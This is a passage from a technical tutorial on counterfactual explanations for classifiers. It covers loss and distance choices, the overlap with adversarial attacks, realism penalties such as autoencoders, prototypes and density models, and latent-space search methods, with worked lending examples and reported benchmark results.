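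Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They asked what would have to differ for a patient's risk score to be 0.5, and the three counterfactuals they report all score 0.51. One changes only the patient's two-hour serum insulin level, to 154.3. A score of 0.51 crosses the 0.5 boundary only if the patient started below it, so it's always worth running the finished counterfactual through the classifier.

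The squared loss also penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short, which matters when a feature can only change in whole steps. For the earlier lender, who scores income and existing loans, an applicant with an income of £43,000 and two loans scores −0.2. Paying off one loan would raise the score to 0.3, and the lender would accept. But with a target of 0, the squared loss is 0.04 before the repayment and 0.09 after it, so the search would favour the application that the lender refuses.

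A hinge loss falls to zero once the score passes the threshold by a chosen margin. According to *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), DiCE uses a hinge loss where Wachter and colleagues use a squared one. *DECE* (2020), which describes a tool for exploring a model's decisions, uses a ranking loss with zero margin for the same term. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is another option, but it never quite reaches zero. It keeps favoring higher confidence, so only the distance term limits how far the candidate moves from the query.

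DiCE also puts the adjustable weight on the distance instead of the prediction loss, so the search must start with a large weight and reduce it. In the experiments of *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, the weight started at 10 and fell until DiCE found enough counterfactuals. The basic form of the objective has lasted despite these variations. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) still describes DiCE's objective as the sum of a prediction loss, a distance cost and a diversity term.

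### Choosing a distance

The counterfactual that a search finds depends heavily on the distance measure, as the law-school network of Wachter and colleagues shows. Their third student, who is Black, had a grade-point average (GPA) of 3.3 and scored 28 on the LSAT entrance exam. The network predicted a first-year grade of −0.77, on a scale where the average is 0. The search then sought the nearest input with a prediction of 0. The dataset codes race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but a gradient search treats this code as an ordinary number.

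| Distance | GPA, LSAT and race from the direct search | The same with race restricted to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
| Normalised Euclidean | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 |
| L1 divided by MAD | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |

If race is coded as 0 or 1, a value of −0.3 has no meaning. Attack algorithms usually cap each value to a sensible range, but that would still allow fractions such as 0.4. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the result closer to the query. This takes little computation for one yes-or-no feature, but ten such features would need 1,024 runs.

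Restricting race did not rescue the squared Euclidean distance,

d(x0, x′) = Σ (x0,k − x′k)²

where k runs over the features. It gave the third student a GPA of 5.3, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and two others got 8.4 and −1.6. The trouble is that one point of GPA counts as much as one point on the LSAT, although LSAT scores vary far more. Raising the LSAT from 28 to 33.5 would add about 30 to the squared distance, while raising the GPA by two whole points adds only 4.

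The normalised version divides each squared difference by the feature's standard deviation. This keeps the student's GPA close to its original value, but all three features still change. Dividing by the variance is more common because it removes the units completely.

The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend as a first choice adds up absolute differences, which makes it an L1 distance, and divides each by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

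d(x0, x′) = Σ |x0,k − x′k| / MADk

MADk = median over records j of |Xj,k − median of feature k|

For incomes of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 thousand pounds, the median is 30 and the absolute deviations are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 10, so the MAD is 5. If the highest earner made £200,000 instead, the MAD would still be 5, while the standard deviation would rise from about 7 to 69. A raise of £15,000 therefore adds 3 to the distance with or without the outlier. But the MAD is zero for any feature where more than half of the records share a value, as with many yes-or-no features and the black border pixels of an image, and the formula then needs a different scale.

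With this distance and the restriction on race, the third student's explanation was an LSAT of 33.5 and being white, with the GPA unchanged.

The L1 distance gives sparse answers because each unit of change adds the same amount to the distance, however far a feature has already moved. For the two-rating lender, raising x1 by one unit adds 3 to the score, while lowering x2 by one unit adds only 1. Since both changes add equally to the L1 distance, the closest counterfactual changes only x1. It is (0.67, 0), at a distance of 0.67, while (0.6, −0.2) is at a distance of 0.8. Under the squared distance, a small first change adds very little. Lowering x2 by 0.01, for example, adds only 0.0001. The closest counterfactual therefore changes every feature that affects the score, at least a little.

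The sparsity of the counterfactuals varies. In *Latent-CF*, Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) tested several searches on a network that tells handwritten fours from nines. Plain gradient descent towards a probability of 0.5 changed 96.9 per cent of the pixels, and using the L1 distance with MAD scaling cut this to 46.5 per cent. On loan data, both searches changed five of the six features (83.3 per cent). One likely reason for these high figures is that gradient steps rarely leave a value exactly unchanged, and even negligible changes count.

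In this test, the plain search lowered one applicant's predicted default probability from 94.6 per cent to 50.0 per cent. It cut the loan from $22,000 to $13,300, raised annual income from $51,000 to $79,500 and the credit score from 589 to 654, and also changed the interest rate and the debt-to-income ratio. Only the loan term stayed the same, so an applicant would struggle to learn much from the result.

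*GradCFA* (2026) keeps the L1 distance with MAD scaling and adds a separate count of features that change by at least a chosen threshold. The threshold keeps negligible changes out of the count. Because the count changes in jumps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it is better for comparing finished counterfactuals than for guiding a search.

Another approach is to make a finished counterfactual sparser. Growing Spheres does this by resetting one feature at a time in a fixed order. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) gives a more thorough algorithm that tries different combinations of features to reset, continuing with each as long as the decision stays flipped. Among the counterfactuals it can't make any sparser, it returns the one closest to the query. This is feasible for five changed features, which have at most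 32 combinations, but not for an image in which half the pixels have changed.

All three distances in the law-school test treat the features as unrelated. The Mahalanobis distance also takes their correlations into account:

d(x0, x′)² = (x′ − x0)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x0)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. If the two credit ratings each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, the point (0.6, −0.2) is at a distance of 4.0 from the query. The closest boundary point is now (0.98, 0.94), at a distance of 0.99, where both ratings have risen. The DACE method combines this distance with a penalty on outliers and uses an exact solver. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports tests in which DACE found counterfactuals for only part of the test set and had trouble with large tree-based models. The distance works for two ratings that rise together, but it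 can't describe which arrangements of 784 pixels look like a digit, because a covariance matrix captures only straight-line relationships.

### The same search as an adversarial attack

Some well-known attacks on image classifiers solve almost the same problem as the counterfactual search. DeepFool, for example, looks for the smallest change that flips a decision. It repeatedly takes the step

δ = −f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖² × ∇f(x)

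where f is the score and ∇f its gradient. For the two-rating lender, the score is −2 and the gradient is (3, −1), so the first step is 2/10 × (3, −1) = (0.6, −0.2). This is exactly the point that the counterfactual search approaches under the squared Euclidean distance.

Wachter and colleagues saw an advantage in this overlap with adversarial attacks, because the same optimisation techniques can compute counterfactuals efficiently, even for very large networks. Besides warning about unrealistic images, they objected to the distance measures used in most attacks, which favour small changes to many variables over larger changes to a few.

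In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) measured how similar the results of counterfactual searches and adversarial attacks are. They compared Wachter and colleagues' search with DeepFool and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises a distance plus c times a classification loss. They also compared C-CHVAE, which searches a latent space for counterfactuals, with the Natural Adversarial Example attack (NAE), which similarly searches a generator's latent codes.

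For a score that is linear near the query, they derived upper bounds on how far apart the results can be. Let w be the gradient, I the identity matrix and μ the weight on the distance term, which is 1/λ in Wachter and colleagues' notation. With a target score of 0, the distance between the counterfactual and DeepFool's adversarial example is at most

|f(x0)| × ‖(1/μ)(I − wwᵀ / (μ + ‖w‖²)) − I / ‖w‖²‖ × ‖w‖

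The bound contains the factor |f(x0)|, so it shrinks as the query gets closer to the decision boundary. The two results become identical as μ approaches 0. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a similar bound, and its result also matches for the right value of c, which is 0.2 for the two-rating lender.

These bounds can be very loose. For the two-rating lender with μ = 1, the counterfactual and DeepFool's result are 0.06 apart, but the bound is 5.7. Every pair of results in the experiments stayed within its bound, but this is not very informative when the bounds can be so loose. C-CHVAE and NAE have a different bound. If the generator stretches the distance between any two codes by at most a factor of L, their outputs differ by at most L times the sum of their search radii.

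The measured similarity is better evidence. Pawelczyk and colleagues used records of 48,842 people with income as the outcome (Adult), 10,000 defendants with release on bail as the outcome (COMPAS) and 1,000 credit applicants. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset, then had every method turn unfavourable predictions into favourable ones, with all features free to change. For each query, they ranked the features by how the counterfactual changed them, did the same for the adversarial example, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These are the averages for the neural networks:

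| Counterfactual method and dataset | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | NAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter search, COMPAS | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Wachter search, Adult | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE, COMPAS | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| C-CHVAE, Adult | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Whether a method searches in the input space or in a latent space seems to matter more than whether its purpose is to explain or to attack. But C-CHVAE and NAE agree almost perfectly partly because Pawelczyk and colleagues gave both methods the same autoencoder. The experiments also probably overstate how closely a sparse counterfactual resembles an attack, because they all used the Euclidean distance rather than the L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend. For the two-rating lender, the L1 counterfactual is (0.67, 0), while DeepFool's answer is still (0.6, −0.2). All the data were tabular, whereas the best-known adversarial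 examples are images.

### What separates a counterfactual from an adversarial example

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, but argue that they differ in meaning. A person can understand and discuss a change in income, but not a change in 400 pixel values. Browne and Swift conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret the networks' hidden layers.

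*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2021) argues that adversarial examples differ formally from counterfactuals because the classifier must get an adversarial example wrong, while a counterfactual need not be misclassified. If a classifier never made mistakes, a search starting from an image of a three could still find a similar-looking nine, which would be a counterfactual, but it could never find an adversarial example.

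His loan example makes the same distinction. An applicant receives a counterfactual when she learns that she would have gotten the loan with €5,000 more salary and one fewer outstanding loan. She could also discover that she would get the loan by claiming two more pets than she has. This is an attack because nothing about her has changed and the bank probably won't check.

Freiesleben also sees a smaller difference in how close the result must be. An attacker needs an input close enough to pass unnoticed, and may even want to go past the boundary, since such attacks transfer better to other classifiers. A counterfactual has to be as close as possible, or it may point to irrelevant features. Suppose the closest counterfactual for a woman changes only her salary, and a slightly more distant one changes her salary and her gender. If she receives the second, she will think her gender counted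 against her, even if it had no effect on the decision.

This account also explains why the same objective tends to produce usable counterfactuals for tabular data but adversarial examples for images. Real images fill a tiny part of the input space, and images of different classes are usually far apart. The nearest input that the classifier assigns to another class is therefore likely to lie in a region without training data, where the classifier's output is unreliable. Tabular data usually have fewer features and simpler relationships between them, so a sparse change is more likely to leave those relationships intact.

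The search can go wrong even with only two features. A second lender with the score x1 + x2 − 2 would make the same decision as the two-rating lender for every applicant whose ratings are equal, but its closest counterfactual to (0, 0) would be (1, 1) instead of (0.6, −0.2). Real applicants have nearly equal ratings, so the data barely determine which score a classifier learns, even though the counterfactual depends almost entirely on that score.

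Freiesleben's criterion is harder to apply to this case than to an image of a digit, where anyone can see whether the classifier misread it. The lender is wrong to approve an applicant at (0.6, −0.2) if such a person would not repay, but there are no such people to observe. By Freiesleben's definitions, an input without a true label cannot be an adversarial example.

*Counterfactual Training* (2026) avoids the problem by defining adversarial examples by the size of the change instead of by misclassification. During a counterfactual search, its training method saves the most altered input that is still within a small distance of the query, then trains the classifier to be robust to that input. This provides adversarial training with almost no extra computation. Conversely, *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses attack strategies to find counterfactuals for classifiers of networks, such as social networks,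 because attacks are good at identifying which added connections would flip a decision.

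## Penalties that keep a counterfactual realistic

The search for the two-rating lender ended at (0.6, −0.2) because its objective contained only the score and the distance from the query. The most direct remedy is to add a third term that is large for unrealistic inputs:

λ × prediction loss + distance from the query + μ × implausibility

The search still changes the input itself, one gradient step at a time. Methods differ in their measure of implausibility, which can be an autoencoder's reconstruction error, the distance to a typical member of the target class, the distance to real records or an estimated density.

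### Reconstruction error

The reconstruction penalty comes from work on contrastive explanations, which name what is absent from an input as well as what is present. A doctor might diagnose flu because a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, which would suggest pneumonia. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, call the missing symptoms pertinent negatives. Finding them is a counterfactual search that may only add to the input, for example by brightening pixels of a digit but never darkening them. The search looks for the change δ that minimises

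c × f(x0 + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x0 + δ − D(E(x0 + δ))‖₂²

Here f is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. It stops falling once another class leads by a chosen margin. The two middle terms keep the change sparse and small. The last term is the plausibility penalty, which is the squared length of the reconstruction error.

On handwritten digits, the penalty made the changes easier to see. For example, the horizontal line that turns a four into a nine was much more pronounced. Dhurandhar and colleagues left the autoencoder out of their other two experiments. One used brain scans of only 293 people, too few to train an autoencoder. The other used company invoices, where every permitted combination of values was reasonable, so the penalty was unnecessary. Even without it, experts accepted about 95 per cent of the pertinent negatives for a sample of 45 invoices.

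For the two-rating lender, the ideal autoencoder replaces both ratings with their average, and its squared reconstruction error is (x1 − x2)²/2. If the candidate has to stay on the decision boundary, the search minimises

x1² + x2² + μ(x1 − x2)²/2, subject to x2 = 3x1 − 2

Substituting for x2 and setting the derivative to zero gives

x′ = ((3 + μ)/(5 + μ), (μ − 1)/(5 + μ))

| μ | x′ | Difference between ratings | Distance from the query |
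|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, −0.20) | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.00) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 20 | (0.92, 0.76) | 0.16 | 1.19 |
| 100 | (0.98, 0.94) | 0.04 | 1.36 |

As μ grows, the counterfactual approaches (1, 1), where the ratings are equal and the distance is 1.41, more than twice that of the closest counterfactual. The penalty also changes the explanation the applicant receives, because the second rating has to fall when μ is below 1 and rise when μ is above 1, even though its weight in the lender's score is always negative.

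### Class prototypes

A low reconstruction error shows that an input looks like the data in general, but not that it looks like the target class. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) gives the example of a house that a model values at less than £500,000. Adding only bedrooms might push the valuation over that figure. The result would still resemble houses in general, but not those worth more than £500,000, which also tend to have more floor space. Similarly, a search that started from a handwritten five and used the reconstruction penalty produced a supposed three that still looked like a five, and the autoencoder reconstructed it as a five.

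Their loss therefore has an extra term:

L = c·L_pred + β·L1 + L2 + L_AE + L_proto

L_pred is the function f from the contrastive method, and L1 and L2 are its two distance terms. L_AE is the reconstruction penalty, including its weight γ, and is optional. The new term pulls the candidate's code towards a prototype, a typical code for another class:

L_proto = θ‖E(x0 + δ) − proto‖₂²

The method computes the prototype before the search starts:

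1. Run the classifier on a sample of training data and group the records by predicted class.
2. Encode every record, and in each class other than the query's, find the K records whose codes are closest to the query's code.
3. Average those K codes to get the prototype of the class.
4. Choose the prototype closest to the query's code. Its class becomes the target.

Suppose an applicant's code is the average of the two ratings, and the prototype for accepted applicants is the code of (1.5, 1.5), which is 1.5. Without a prediction loss, the sum of the squared distance and L_proto is smallest where both ratings equal 1.5θ/(2 + θ). With θ = 4 this is (1, 1), which is on the boundary. With θ = 8 it is (1.2, 1.2), which is further than necessary.

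The prototype can therefore flip the decision by itself, but it doesn't stop the search at the boundary. Van Looveren and Klaise limit the overshoot by returning the closest valid candidate that the search passed through, but some overshoot remains. When Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the loan applicant with a 94.6 per cent predicted default probability, the prototype method lowered that probability to 35.4 per cent, while plain gradient descent stopped at 50.0. The prototype method left the loan amount unchanged but raised the income to $85,600 and cut the term from 60 months to 36.

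The reconstruction penalty is still useful alongside the prototype penalty because very different inputs can share a code. An applicant at (2, 1) has the same average rating as one at (1.5, 1.5), so L_proto is zero for both. Only L_AE is larger for the first applicant, whose two ratings differ.

Van Looveren and Klaise tested combinations of these terms, all of which included the two distance terms. They generated 1,500 counterfactual digits with each combination, using K = 5.

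| Other terms in the loss | Seconds per counterfactual | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| L_pred | 13.1 | 5,158 |
| L_pred, L_AE | 8.4 | 2,380 |
| L_pred, L_proto | 3.1 | 835 |
| L_pred, L_AE, L_proto | 2.3 | 497 |
| L_proto | 1.9 | 777 |
| L_AE, L_proto | 4.0 | 1,116 |

The prototype accounted for most of the gain in speed. It also improved realism more than the reconstruction penalty, L_AE, did, at least on IM1, which compares how well autoencoders for the two classes rebuild the counterfactual. Adding L_AE to a loss that already had the prototype made IM1 slightly worse. The simplest loss gave the sparsest counterfactuals, but these still looked like the original digit.

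Realism also improved at first as K grew, because the prototype moved away from the boundary and became more typical. It declined when the average covered the whole class, which includes examples that resemble other digits.

A second experiment used 30 features of cell nuclei: the mean, error and worst values of ten attributes such as radius. It used no encoder, and its prototype was the real record in the target class that was kth nearest to the query in the original features. With the prototype, the search tended to change several values of the same attribute together. This is realistic, since a nucleus with a larger worst radius usually has a larger mean radius too, and the two-rating lender needs the same behaviour. The prototype also cut the time per counterfactual from 2.7 seconds to 0.35.

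### Distance to real records

Using a real record as the prototype fixes the destination before the search begins. A neighbour penalty instead looks up the records nearest to the current candidate. The version in the evolutionary search that Dandl and colleagues describe is a weighted average of the distances to the k nearest records:

w₁d(x′, r₁) + … + w_k d(x′, r_k)

This penalty can be unreliable near isolated records. It can also be unreliable in gaps between dense regions, because a candidate just inside a gap may still be close to a record at the gap's edge.

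The raw distance also means little without knowing how closely packed the records are. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, therefore divide it by a local yardstick. They find the nearest training record a that the classifier correctly puts in the target class, then compute

distance from x′ to a / distance from a to its own nearest neighbour in that class

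Suppose the two-rating lender's accepted applicants have ratings of (1.1, 1.1), (1.2, 1.2) and so on upwards. The counterfactual (0.6, −0.2) is 1.39 from the nearest accepted applicant, who is 0.14 from the next one, so the ratio is 1.39/0.14, or about 9.8. For (1, 1) the ratio is 1. On a two-feature version of the iris dataset, one algorithm's counterfactual for a flower had a ratio of 0.82, and another algorithm's had a ratio of 12.98.

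This ratio is the simplest case of the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Scores well above 1 indicate an outlier. *ACE* (2025) sets a cut-off on this factor, typically 1.5, and gives an infinite penalty to candidates above it and none to the rest, so no weight needs tuning. However, this jump in the penalty gives a gradient search no direction to follow, so the penalty works better for methods that sample candidates.

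### Estimated density

A density model estimates how common inputs are at every point, including between the records. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, make density a requirement instead of a penalty:

minimise d(x0, x′), subject to h(x′) = y′ and p(x′ | y′) ≥ τ

where h is the classifier's decision, y′ the target class and τ the lowest acceptable density for that class. They model the density as a mixture of several normal distributions. Since a mixture's density is at least as high as that of its largest component, it's enough for one component to reach τ. The inputs where a component does so form an ellipsoid, and for a linear classifier an exact solver can find the closest valid point inside it. The method solves one such problem per component and keeps the closest result.

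For the two-rating lender, assume that the ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, and for simplicity use the density of all applicants, not just the accepted ones. Half of the applicants lie where the density is above 0.40. The density is 0.0003 at (0.6, −0.2) and 0.09 at (0.8, 0.4). With τ = 0.40, the closest counterfactual is (0.92, 0.75), almost the same as with a reconstruction penalty of μ = 20. But τ is easier to choose than μ, because τ = 0.40 means that the counterfactual must be at least as typical as the median applicant.

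Mixtures of normal distributions fit complicated data poorly, especially when there are many features. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, replace them with a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms data into a normal distribution through reversible steps and can therefore compute a density for any input. Their method, PPCEF, also turns the constraints back into penalties:

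d(x0, x′) + λ[max(0.5 + ε − P(y′ | x′), 0) + max(τ − p(x′ | y′), 0)]

P(y′ | x′) is the probability that the classifier gives the target class. Both penalties are hinge losses, so only the distance matters once the candidate meets both requirements. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses the same form, with log densities, to train a generator.

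A penalty without a threshold keeps affecting the search even when the candidate is already realistic. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) keeps the candidate on the boundary and minimises ½‖δ‖² − β log p, where p is the density of the candidate's code. If p is instead the density of the two ratings themselves, the answer moves towards (0.98, 0.94) as β grows. This is the boundary point with the smallest Mahalanobis distance from the query.

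Wielopolski and colleagues compared PPCEF with other penalty methods on several datasets. These are the results for small images of digits with 64 pixels and a logistic regression as the classifier:

| Method | Share above the density threshold | Local outlier factor | L1 distance | Seconds for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter search | 8% | 1.20 | 2.5 | 651 |
| Contrastive | 1% | 1.23 | 5.3 | 852 |
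| Prototype | 11% | 1.09 | 2.5 | 1,946 |
| Artelt and Hammer | 4% | 1.69 | 3.3 | 238 |
| PPCEF | 100% | 1.12 | 8.3 | 9 |

The density column favours PPCEF, which optimises exactly this criterion. Artelt and Hammer's method can fail the criterion 96 per cent of the time because it guarantees density only under its own mixture model. The prototype method did slightly better than PPCEF on the local outlier factor, which none of these methods optimises, and changed the image less than a third as much. But PPCEF had a better outlier factor than the prototype method on most of the other datasets, so these results don't settle which penalty produces more realistic counterfactuals.

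### Weights that work against each other

Every added term needs a weight, and changing one weight alters the effect of the others. With λ = 1 and no penalty, the search for the two-rating lender stops at a score of −0.18. Adding the reconstruction penalty with μ = 5 makes it stop at −0.46. The penalty forces the ratings to rise together, which raises the score more slowly than moving them apart. λ has to increase to 3 to bring the score back to −0.18.

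Dhurandhar and colleagues choose c by trial and error. They start at 0.1, run 1,000 steps and multiply c by ten if no candidate has flipped the decision. With nine rounds, one query takes 9,000 steps. Van Looveren and Klaise report that with their plainest loss, most of the search time went to finding a suitable c. With the prototype term, they could keep c at 1 and β at 0.1, and any θ from 10 to 200 worked well on the cell data.

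One-sided penalties also make tuning easier. In PPCEF a single λ covers both requirements, and its exact value matters little once it is large enough. On a two-feature test dataset, 46 per cent of the counterfactuals were valid with λ = 1 and 99 per cent with λ = 5, while the average distance stayed at 0.34. Replacing the one-sided prediction loss with cross-entropy raised the average distance on law-school data from 0.23 to 0.60.

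*CounterFlowNet* (2026) multiplies its scores for validity, closeness, plausibility and sparsity instead of adding them. In a sum, a candidate's closeness can make up for very low plausibility. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher sum than three scores of 0.6, but a lower product (0.08 against 0.22). Each score is raised to an exponent between 0 and 1, and users can switch off a criterion by setting its exponent to 0. Returning a Pareto set, as the evolutionary search does, avoids combining the scores. But closeness and plausibility still conflict when few real records lie near the boundary, which Dandl and colleagues say is often the case.

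### Slow searches and awkward features

A search that can only query the classifier has to estimate each gradient numerically, with two calls per feature. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, that means 1,568 calls at every step. If the search drops L_pred and relies on the prototype, it needs only one call per step, to check the decision. In Van Looveren and Klaise's test, this cut the time for 100 steps from 55 seconds to 0.5. However, the classifier then affects the result only through the labels used to build the prototype and the check that ends the search.

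Brughmans and colleagues point out that numerical gradients are a particular problem for tabular data, where the best classifiers are often ensembles of trees. To handle categorical features, Van Looveren and Klaise place the categories on a number line. One of their measures of distance between two categories is the sum of the absolute differences in how often the classifier predicts each class. If the classifier accepts 60 per cent of engineers and 50 per cent of nurses, the distance is 0.1 for acceptance plus 0.1 for rejection, or 0.2. The search moves along the line and rounds to the nearest category before checking the classifier's decision.

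The prototype method is still slow, with an average run of 474 seconds in *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets. It was among the sparsest but also the slowest. PPCEF combined near-perfect validity with high density, and no method was best on every measure. Much of PPCEF's speed comes from processing all queries in one batch, while most of its competitors handle them one at a time.

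### Autoencoders that rebuild unrealistic inputs

A reconstruction penalty works only if the autoencoder reconstructs unrealistic inputs badly, and training doesn't ensure this because it only lowers the error on real data. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct some inputs arbitrarily far from the data. For example, the autoencoder for the two ratings has zero error at (100, 100), although no applicant is anywhere near that point. Bouman and Heskes also show that networks with the common ReLU activation, which is piecewise linear, can behave in the same way.

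In a counterfactual search, the distance term keeps candidates from straying far from the original input. The gaps between classes are more of a concern because the search has to cross them. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on handwritten zeros and ones and found a code between the two groups that decoded to a mixture of both digits. The autoencoder rebuilt this image with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for any real training image was 1.61, so a reconstruction penalty would have favoured the mixture over every real training image. These low-error regions appeared in only some runs, depending on the digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes vanished after one round of training and returned after the next.

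Researchers have tried several ways to stop autoencoders from reconstructing unrealistic inputs well. Adding a memory module limits the problem but makes the autoencoder much worse at reconstructing real data. Checking whether an input's code lies in a dense part of the latent space helps in some cases, but Bouman and Heskes found that unrealistic inputs can have codes close to those of real ones. Sigmoid activations reduce the problem far from the data, but not always between clusters. A more thorough change is to train the autoencoder to reconstruct inputs outside the data badly, which turns its reconstruction error into a kind of energy function.

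An autoencoder can rebuild unrealistic data well, and Bouman and Heskes recommend at least testing for this fault before relying on one. If the code is two-dimensional, users can decode a grid of codes and look for unrealistic outputs that the autoencoder rebuilds well. With longer codes, they can use gradient descent to search for such outputs. They can also check a finished counterfactual without depending on the autoencoder, by measuring its distance to real records in the original features.

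## Searching in an autoencoder's latent space

A penalty makes unrealistic inputs costly, but the search can still return one if it gains enough elsewhere in the objective. Latent search instead removes most of them from consideration. It adjusts the autoencoder's code z rather than the input, so every candidate is an output of the decoder. *Counterfactual Training* writes both kinds of search as one problem:

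minimise over z: loss(f(g(z)), target) + λ × penalty(g(z))

If g leaves z unchanged, this is a search over inputs. If g is a decoder, it is a latent search.

### Encode, decode, check, step

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Train an autoencoder, usually on the data that trained the classifier. It needs no labels, and the classifier stays as it is.
2. Encode the query to get the starting code, z = E(x0).
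3. Decode z and run the classifier on the result, D(z).
4. If the classifier puts D(z) in the target class, stop and return D(z).
5. Otherwise move z a short way in a direction that improves the objective, and go back to step 3.

The encoder runs only once per query, while the decoder and classifier run at every step. A gradient search gets its direction from the chain rule. If the matrix J lists how fast each input feature changes as each number in the code changes, then

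gradient with respect to z = Jᵀ ∇f(D(z))

In the two-rating lender example, the score is 3x1 − x2 − 2, the query is (0, 0), and the ideal decoder for two equal ratings is D(z) = (z, z). The score's gradient is (3, −1) and J is (1, 1), so the gradient with respect to z is 3 − 1 = 2. Raising z by 0.1 raises both ratings by 0.1 and the score by 0.2. The search over inputs moved the ratings apart, but a search over z can't, because the decoder always outputs equal ratings.

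As a function of the code z, the score is 2z − 2. It is zero at z = 1, so the latent search returns the counterfactual (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the query. The closest counterfactual overall, (0.6, −0.2), is 0.63 away. The reconstruction penalty also approached (1, 1) as its weight grew, but the latent search finds this point without such a weight.

### What the decoder rules out

If the code has k numbers, the search can move in only k independent directions. With 20 numbers for an image of 784 pixels, the decoder's outputs form a surface of at most 20 dimensions, and almost all combinations of pixels lie off it. An adversarial example typically needs many small, unrelated pixel changes. A decoder that has learned to draw digits can hardly produce these, because changing its code alters the slant or shape of a stroke and leaves the black pixels at the edge of the image almost unchanged.

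The same property is useful for time series, such as heart recordings. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey, reports that latent methods can preserve patterns over long stretches that are hard to enforce point by point. It also warns that the numbers in a code have no obvious meaning, which can make the suggested changes harder to act on.

Whether the counterfactuals are close and realistic depends on the autoencoder. A tutorial by the software project JuliaTrustworthyAI says they can be expected to be realistic only if the generative model is well specified, and that training the model may take more computation than the search saves by working in fewer dimensions. The decoder must have learned the important relationships between features, including those in the target class. The search must stay among codes similar to those of the training data. The decoded starting code must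 also resemble the query, or the counterfactual will include changes that the search didn't make.

### Three versions of the search

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, started from a constrained problem: find the closest input that flips the decision and whose density is above a threshold. They replaced the density constraint with a decoder and turned the other constraint into a loss. Their algorithm, REVISE, follows the gradient of

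ℓ(f(D(z)), target) + λ · c(x0, D(z))

where ℓ is a classification loss and c is a distance between inputs. It starts at E(x0) and stops when the decision flips.

Latent-CF, which Balasubramanian and colleagues intended as the simplest possible baseline, drops the second term. It minimises only the gap between the classifier's probability and a target probability, and stops once this is within a tolerance. Nothing in the objective keeps the counterfactual close to the query, so closeness depends on starting at the query's code, E(x0), and stopping early. If the score is a linear function of the code, plain gradient descent goes straight to the boundary point with the nearest code. With neural networks, the direction of descent changes along the way, and nothing pulls the code back towards E(x0).

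C-CHVAE, introduced by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, needs no gradients. It applies the idea behind Growing Spheres to latent codes. The algorithm samples random codes in a thin shell around the query's code, E(x0), then decodes and classifies them. If any candidates change the classifier's decision, it returns the one whose code is closest to E(x0). Otherwise, it moves to the next shell out. If the shells leave the range of the training codes before it finds a counterfactual, it reports that none is consistent with the data.

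For the two-rating lender, suppose each shell is 0.25 wide. The first four shells cover codes up to a distance of 1 and contain no approved applicant except at the outer edge. The fifth covers codes from 1 to 1.25 and from −1.25 to −1. About half of its samples are positive, and the lender approves all of those. With 100 samples, the closest approved one is typically at about z = 1.005, so the counterfactual is almost exactly (1, 1).

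| | REVISE | Latent-CF | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises | Prediction loss plus λ times distance | Prediction loss | Change in the code, if the decision flips |
| Changes z by | Gradient steps | Gradient steps | Random samples in growing shells |
| Access to the classifier | Gradient | Gradient | Decisions |
| Closeness | Between inputs | Only through the starting point | Between codes |
| Autoencoder | Variational | Plain or variational | Variational, conditioned on immutable features |

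Random sampling works well for short codes, but nothing guides its choice of direction. In a code of 64 numbers, only a small fraction of directions may be useful, so the search may need many samples per shell or go further than necessary.

### How much weight to give the distance

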